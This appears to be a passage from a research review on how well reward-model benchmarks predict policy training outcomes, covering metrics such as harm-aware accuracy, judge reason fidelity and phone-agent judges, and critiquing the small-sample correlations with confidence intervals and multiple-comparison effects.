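The degree of overoptimization predicted both best-of-64 and PPO results well, with an r² above 0.7 for PPO. But measuring it took more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for benchmarks that needed fewer and would still track it. Benchmarks that tracked it more closely also predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. The strict version of the three-by-three design, in which every right answer must beat every wrong one, has an r² of 0.94 with the degree of overoptimization and 0.74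 with PPO results. The averaged version tracks overoptimization less closely (0.89) but predicts PPO results better (0.83). Kim and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They advise using the degree of overoptimization to check a benchmark rather than as the goal.

The advice is sensible, but there may be a simpler reason for it. Despite its name, the measure doesn't require true quality to fall, and a reward model that picks at random would score about 1. The measure summarizes best-of-n performance over many values of n, so a benchmark that fits it perfectly is a benchmark for best-of-n. Strict scoring resembles best-of-n, in which one overrated wrong answer leads to a wrong pick, whereas PPO learns from the scores of all the answers. The numbers behind the warning are also fragile. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct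 as the policy, strict and averaged scoring have nearly the same r² with PPO, at 0.79 and 0.82.

### Pairs or whole rankings

Frick and colleagues computed seven metrics from the same human votes and compared how well each predicted the Arena scores of the nine policies in their experiment. Accuracy on individual pairs predicted the scores best. The Spearman and Kendall correlations between a reward model's ranking of 20 language models and the human ranking had almost no relation to the scores. Measures of confidence and a comparison of each language model's win rates against the others fell in between.

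Frick and colleagues attribute this to accuracy being a more detailed measure. Accuracy tests each preference separately, whereas a ranking of language models averages over thousands of preferences, so many errors cancel out. A benchmark that only checks whether a reward model reproduces a public leaderboard can therefore miss errors that affect training.

On the correctness tests, pairwise accuracy and AUC predicted training results better than the peak or the end of the best-of-K curve. AUC had some predictive power even on tests where the other metrics had none. The researchers caution that the curves could be more useful with algorithms more prone to overoptimization than DPO. Adjusting the Arena scores for style slightly weakened the predictions from the human votes and did not change those from the correctness tests.

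### Harm-aware accuracy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* turns its theory of harmful and harmless errors into a metric. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of items for which

highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score on the prompt)

Suppose a reward model gives the policy's answers to a prompt an average score of 0.5, and scores the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. Ranking accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because both answers score below average and training will tend to make both less likely. If the rejected answer scored 0.6, both metrics would count an error.

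To compute the metric, a developer samples answers from the policy and averages the reward model's scores for them. This takes little compute compared with a training run, and the same sample can be reused for every candidate reward model. The researchers also tried giving more weight to items whose answers the policy is likely to write.

To test the metric, they trained four small policies (two Llama 3.2 models, one OLMo 2 and one Qwen3) with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. They trained each one with 13 reward models that span a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and repeated every run three times. ArmoRM served as the gold reward. Besides the Spearman correlation, they calculated what a developer loses by trusting the metric, which is its selection regret:

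selection regret = 100 × (largest gain − gain with the chosen reward model) / largest gain

If the best of the 13 reward models raises the gold reward by 0.20 and the most accurate one raises it by 0.15, the selection regret is 25%. Selection regret reflects a developer's problem better than correlation does, because errors at the bottom of the ranking don't affect it.

Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the gains and a lower selection regret than ranking accuracy. The pattern was similar with other prompts, with another gold reward and with a GPT model as the judge. Weighting items by the policy's probabilities didn't help consistently, so rare answers don't seem to be the main problem with ranking accuracy. But even the best variant's correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative for some combinations, so it is still a poor basis for choosing a reward model.

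The researchers suspect two causes: a ranking gives only coarse information about answer quality, and benchmarks cover too few of the relevant prompts and answers. Harm-aware accuracy also counts an item as correct whenever all its rejected answers score below the policy's average, whatever the preferred answer scores. If a benchmark's answers come from language models much weaker than the policy, almost any reward model could approach 100%. The metric therefore needs answers about as good as the policy's own.

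### Checking a judge's reasons

A generative reward model produces an explanation with its verdict, so a benchmark can evaluate both. *R-Align* compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differ by less than one point on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and the PPE human votes. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B, although its reward rose in both runs.

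The researchers found that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. For example, a judge may correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained by that judge would learn to write bullet points. To measure this, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each item, from the label or from the comments of human annotators. It then checked whether the judge's explanation named the same decisive difference. The fidelity score is

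fidelity score = items with the right verdict and matching reasons / all items

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B has an accuracy of 74.1%, but its reasons fail Gemini's check in 40.0% of its correct verdicts. Its fidelity score, the share of all verdicts that are correct and have reasons that pass the check, is therefore 44.5%. RRM-32B is slightly more accurate, at 74.7%, but its fidelity score is lower, at 30.6%. Gemini's checks agreed well with human checks on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, with an F1 score of 0.90.

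Across seven judges, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the trained policy's average result, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. The fidelity score's correlation was 0.92 on RewardBench 2 and 0.96 on the PPE votes. Most of its advantage over accuracy comes from one judge, RRM-32B, whose trained policy collapsed. Without this judge, the published results give correlations on HelpSteer3 of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score, and six judges are too few to show that the two metrics differ.

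For two of the remaining judges, the fidelity score and the policy's average moved in opposite directions. Further training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the average of the policy trained with it rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4. The same training raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity score by about one point, but its policy's average fell by half a point. The two judges trained to give matching reasons did produce the best policies, which averaged 59.7 with the 8B judge and 61.7 with the 14B one. The fidelity score may therefore be most useful for flagging judges like RRM-32B. It can't be applied to reward models that output only a number.

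### Judges for phone agents

For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the judge usually decides whether the whole attempt succeeded. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 attempts at tasks on Android phones and had people label each as a success or a failure. (This is not the Wang of the reward model comparison.) They call the benchmark MobileJudgeBench. They then trained UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a model that operates a phone, with GRPO and four sources of reward:

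| Source of reward | Accuracy on AndroidWorld attempts | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The success rates, averaged over three runs, follow the same order as the accuracies. With four sources, two of them tied, a random order would match one time in twelve. A checker also graded the trained agents, which probably favours the agent that learned from the rule-based checker. As in the mathematics experiments, the benchmark items come from the same environment as the training tasks.

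GPT-5.2 and Qwen have the same accuracy but make opposite mistakes. Precision, the share of reported successes that are real, is 93.7% for GPT-5.2 and 80.2% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest that false successes harm training more than missed successes because they reward the agent for failing. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did better at its best checkpoint, but the two agents tied on the full task set at the end of training, so the researchers call the result suggestive. When they used judges to rank finished agents, the quality of the ranking had a correlation of 0.00 with precision and 0.89 with accuracy.

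### The evidence for each property

The figures are correlations unless marked r².

| Property of the benchmark or metric | Best-of-n | Training | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts similar to those in use | Matching category helped most in mathematics (0.61 against at most 0.34) | Correlation fell as prompts changed; training-set items beat RewardBench 2 | Moderate: a simulation and 13 real reward models |
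| Answers from the policy itself | No gain (0.64 against 0.75) | Gain within the noise (0.65 against 0.61) | Weak: one simulation |
| Quality of the answers compared | Middling against poor worked best | Very good against middling worked best | Weak: one simulation |
| Right and wrong answers alike in style | Large gain (r² from 0.26 to 0.83) | Large gain (r² from 0.09 to 0.73) | Moderate: large effect, but training tested only in mathematics |
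| Wrong answers from many language models | Gain (r² from 0.55 or 0.68 to 0.83) | Gain (r² from 0.39 or 0.58 to 0.73) | Moderate for best-of-n, weak for training |
| More answers per prompt | Small gain | No consistent gain | Moderate: Wen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues agree |
| Average over pairs instead of strict scoring | Slightly worse (r² 0.87 against 0.94) | Slightly better (r² 0.83 against 0.74) | Weak: ten reward models in PPO |
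| Accuracy on pairs instead of a ranking of language models | Not tested | Clearly better with DPO | Moderate: nine reward models, one policy |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Not tested | Usually better, but below 0.4 | Moderate: 13 reward models, four small policies |
| Checking a judge's reasons | Not tested | 0.95 against 0.37, or 0.90 against 0.81 without one judge | Weak: seven judges, one policy |
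| Accuracy of judges for phone agents | Not tested | Same order as the agents' success | Weak: four sources of reward |

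## How far can the reported correlations be trusted?

Most correlations between benchmark scores and training results are calculated from 6 to 17 reward models. With so few, chance alone can produce a high or low correlation, and researchers' choices of reward models, metrics and checkpoints can shift it further.

### Confidence intervals

A correlation from a handful of reward models is an estimate of what one would find across all comparable ones. A standard method, Fisher's transformation, gives an approximate 95% interval for a correlation r from n reward models:

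1. Calculate z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).
2. Subtract and add 1.96 / √(n − 3).
3. Turn both ends back into correlations with (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1).

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for nine reward models. Here z is 1.02 and the margin is 1.96/√6 = 0.80, so z runs from 0.22 to 1.82 and the correlation from 0.22 to 0.95. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Comparison | Reward models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
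|---|---|---|---|
| PPE and human votes after DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| RewardBench and human votes after DPO | 7 | −0.68 | −0.95 to 0.15 |
| RewardBench 2 and best-of-n | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| RewardBench 2 and best-of-n, models used in PPO | 17 | 0.79 | 0.50 to 0.92 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPO | 17 | −0.04 | −0.51 to 0.45 |
| *R-Align*'s fidelity score and policy-gradient training | 7 | 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.99 |

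The PPE result is consistent with anything from a benchmark that barely predicts human votes to one that predicts them almost perfectly. RewardBench's measured correlation is negative, but the true one could be weakly positive. RewardBench 2's correlation of −0.04 for PPO leaves room for a moderate correlation in either direction, so it doesn't show that the benchmark is useless for PPO. But the best-of-n and PPO intervals for the 17 reward models don't overlap, so the gap between those two correlations is unlikely to be luck.

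The method assumes that the reward models are independent draws from a population, that the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, and that the researchers chose the comparison in advance. None of these assumptions quite holds. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models by varying the starting model, data, learning rate and number of passes, and their 113 include many of these closely related models. If the 113 carry only as much information as 30 unrelated reward models, the interval for 0.87 widens to between 0.74 and 0.94, which is still a strong correlation. Intervals for Spearman correlations should also be slightly wider than the method gives.

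Outliers are a bigger problem. The Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO is 0.72, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.89, but removing model 12 lowers the correlation to 0.21, well outside that interval. The interval formula can't be trusted when one point accounts for most of the correlation. None of these intervals accounts for the effect of changing the policy or training algorithm, either.

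### Picking the best of many metrics

The 0.77 is also the highest of 74 correlations, all with the same nine Arena scores. Frick and colleagues compared seven metrics in seven categories of human votes, and five metrics on five correctness tests. The highest of that many correlations will look good even if none of the metrics is good.

Suppose a metric has no relation to training results. With nine reward models, it still has a 0.8% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.77 or more. If a team tries k independent metrics of this kind, the chance that at least one gets there is 1 − 0.992^k:

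| Useless metrics tried | Median of the highest correlation | Chance that one reaches 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.72 | 32% |
| 74 | 0.76 | 43% |

Real metrics are strongly correlated with each other. A reward model with high accuracy on hard prompts usually has high accuracy on code too, so the 74 metrics behave like a much smaller number of independent ones, though nobody has worked out how small. The last row therefore exaggerates the problem.

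Accuracy over all the votes is a fairer figure, because most people would have picked it before seeing any results. Its correlation is 0.71, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.93. By category, the correlation for accuracy, calculated from the published scores, ranges from 0.57 on mathematics prompts to 0.79 on code prompts. With nine reward models, differences of this size can easily arise by chance, so they don't show that code prompts make the best benchmark. To avoid favoring a metric that did well by chance, a team could choose the metric on one set of reward models and report its correlation on another.

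### Range effects

A correlation also depends on how different the reward models are. Suppose benchmark scores and training results follow a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere, and the correlation is r. If a study includes only reward models whose scores spread u times as widely, the expected correlation becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.41 when the reward models have only a third of the original spread. The benchmark hasn't changed, but the differences between the models are now small compared with the scatter. Adding very bad reward models widens the spread and raises the correlation.

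The data of Malik and colleagues show both. These are the correlations between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results for different selections from the same table:

| Reward models included | Number | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models of the policy's lineage | 9 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| The same, plus three trained on flipped labels | 12 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| All | 17 | −0.04 | 0.72 |
| All except model 12 | 16 | −0.25 | 0.21 |

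A reader could quote the correlation of 0.88 to praise the benchmark or the one of −0.33 to dismiss it. The first row is the relevant one for a developer choosing among competent reward models, but it is also the least certain, with a Spearman interval from −0.82 to 0.43.

The nine PPO results span only 1.2 points, and noise in them limits how high a correlation any benchmark can be expected to reach. If a share q of the variation in the results is real and the rest is luck, even a perfect benchmark can be expected to correlate with them at only about √q, which is 0.71 when half the variation is real.

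In this experiment, real differences may account for almost none of the variation in results. The nine results have a standard deviation of 0.39 points. Models 4 and 7 share the same listed settings but differ by 0.8 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.57 from luck alone. One pair gives only a crude estimate, but luck of that size could explain all the variation. The correlation of −0.33 is therefore no evidence that better reward models train worse policies. It is also little evidence against the benchmark, because this experiment was very unlikely to produce a strong correlation for any benchmark.

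### Six reward models, four measures

*Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) shows how much the choice of correlation measure can matter. It concludes that its benchmark strongly predicts downstream performance, but its Spearman correlations are 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO.

Both correlations, 0.26 and 0.37, were calculated from six reward models, three from Skywork and three from InternLM2. Recalculating them from the published scores gives exactly the same values. A random ranking of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.26 about one time in three, and at least 0.37 one time in four.

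The paper gives four measures of agreement. The last two columns below, calculated from its formulas, show what a random ranking and a perfect one would score:

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO | Random ranking, on average | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted Kendall correlation | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
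| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 1 |

NDCG looks most impressive because it depends almost entirely on which reward model the benchmark ranks first. The model with the best downstream result is worth 63 points, and the others are worth 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. NDCG divides each model's points by log₂(1 + its place on the benchmark), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the sum for a perfect ranking. A ranking scores at least 0.90 if it puts the best model first and at most 0.88 if it doesn't. A benchmark that put the best model first and the other five in reverse order would still score 0.90, even though its Spearman correlation would be −0.14.

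So the 0.92 reflects one success. InternLM2-7B came first on the benchmark and in both downstream tests, but a random benchmark ranking would also have put it first one time in six. That success may matter to a developer who only wants the best model, but one case can't show that the benchmark finds it reliably.

One reward model also causes most of the disagreement. InternLM2-1.8B has the lowest accuracy, 54%, but came second in both downstream tests. Without it, the Spearman correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Another table in the paper gives one Skywork model an average accuracy of 62.0%, while the main results give 68.5%. The lower figure would move this model from second place to fifth and raise the best-of-n correlation from 0.26 to 0.37. The correlations depend too much on one or two reward models to support a claim in either direction.

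The paper defends its rankings on the grounds that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs per domain and is precise to about three points. Using more pairs makes the scores of these six reward models more precise, but it doesn't show how well the benchmark would rank six others. Even among these six, third and fourth place are only 0.1 points apart, well within the three-point margin.

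### Gold rewards, human votes and task scores

Each of the usual measures of downstream quality has a weakness. A gold reward model is easy to run and gives the same score every time, but it is only another reward model. ArmoRM, the gold reward model in several of the experiments, agrees with 60.6% of the human votes in PPE, compared with 59.8% for a baseline that favours longer answers and 68.6% for the best combination of language model judges.

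ArmoRM does more than measure length. When voters preferred the shorter answer, it agreed with them 56.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the length baseline. But the policy that Frick and colleagues trained on ArmoRM's preferences gained only 11 Arena points, and that gain is uncertain. A rise in ArmoRM's gold reward is therefore weak evidence that people would notice an improvement.

A gold reward is more useful for testing a metric under favourable conditions. The main experiment of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used ArmoRM both to decide which answers were better when measuring accuracy and to judge the trained policies. The accuracy items came from the training prompts, and every result was an average of three runs. Ranking accuracy should do well in such a test, yet no version of it reached a correlation of 0.4 with any of the four policies. Disagreement about what counts as a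 good answer can't explain these low correlations, because ArmoRM set the standard for both measurements.

With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.78. The researchers trained all four policies with the same 13 reward models, so the four results aren't independent confirmations. But the pattern held with other judges, so a quirk of ArmoRM is unlikely to explain it.

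Human votes are the most direct evidence of a chatbot's quality. They were also fairly precise in the Arena experiment, where the intervals of about ten points either way imply that chance in the voting accounts for less than a tenth of the variation among the nine policies. But voters can miss a bug or a false statement. Task scores reflect such errors when a program can check the answer, though they leave out much of what users care about.

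In *Personalized RewardBench*, a language model judged the answers against each user's list of requirements. The same lists determined the benchmark's preferred answers, so the benchmark and the downstream test share a definition of quality. The judge agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but these were easy to tell apart. On a scale from 0 to 1 for meeting the user's requirements, people gave the preferred answers an average of 0.97 and the rejected ones 0.12. The small policy's best-of-n picks are harder to separate. The judge gave them averages from 0.18 to 0.23, below the 0.39 it gave the benchmark's rejected answers, so its high agreement with people on the pairs doesn't show that it can rank sixteen poor answers.

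### Shared prompts, best checkpoints and single runs

Frick and colleagues took 7,000 training prompts from the same pool of 50,000 Arena votes that supplied the benchmark. They state that the MMLU-Pro and MATH prompts in training don't appear in PPE, but they don't say this about the 7,000 Arena prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* goes further and tests the policies on the benchmark's own questions. A correlation measured this way overstates how well the benchmark would help someone choose a reward model for other prompts.

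Malik and colleagues took the best checkpoint across several training settings, which favors checkpoints whose scores were raised by chance. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 0.5 points, the highest score would be 0.8 points too high on average, which is two thirds of the spread among the nine strong models. Errors within a run are related, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it would still distort the ranking if some reward models got more attempts than others. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another would remove this bias.

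Repeated runs matter most when training is unstable. *Personalized RewardBench* lists one PPO result per reward model and domain, and trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The starting policy scored between 0.12 and 0.15 in all three domains. After training with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society. The average of 0.14 puts this reward model fourth of six, but a second run might easily have changed its rank. The Arena intervals account for chance variation in the votes but not in training, because each reward model was used to train only one policy.

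### What a convincing study would need

The first constraint is the number of reward models. To detect a true correlation of 0.5 in four out of five attempts, a study needs about 29 independent reward models, and for a correlation of 0.3 it needs about 85. It can need even more to distinguish two benchmarks that both predict fairly well. The reward models should come from different developers and starting models. The study should also report a separate correlation for the competent reward models, because the overall correlation depends heavily on how many bad ones are included.

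Three training runs per combination would make the correlations considerably more reliable. If half the variation between single runs is luck, averaging three runs raises the share due to real differences to 75%, and the highest correlation a perfect benchmark could reach from 0.71 to 0.87. Using at least four policies of different families and sizes, including a current reasoning model, would show whether the ranking of reward models carries over from one policy to another.

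Training each of four policies three times with each of 30 reward models takes 360 runs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports the equivalent of 156, all with policies of at most 3 billion parameters. A team that can't do that many should probably cut some repeat runs before it cuts reward models, unless training is very unstable, because a repeat run doesn't add a reward model to the comparison. It could also evaluate every policy with task scores or a gold reward, and collect human votes on a smaller sample to check that the chosen measure ranks the policies as people do.

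The team should name its main metric before training starts and publish the result of every run, including those that collapse. It should also report selection regret alongside the correlation, with its own uncertainty interval, because a benchmark can rank 30 reward models well overall and still put a poor one first.
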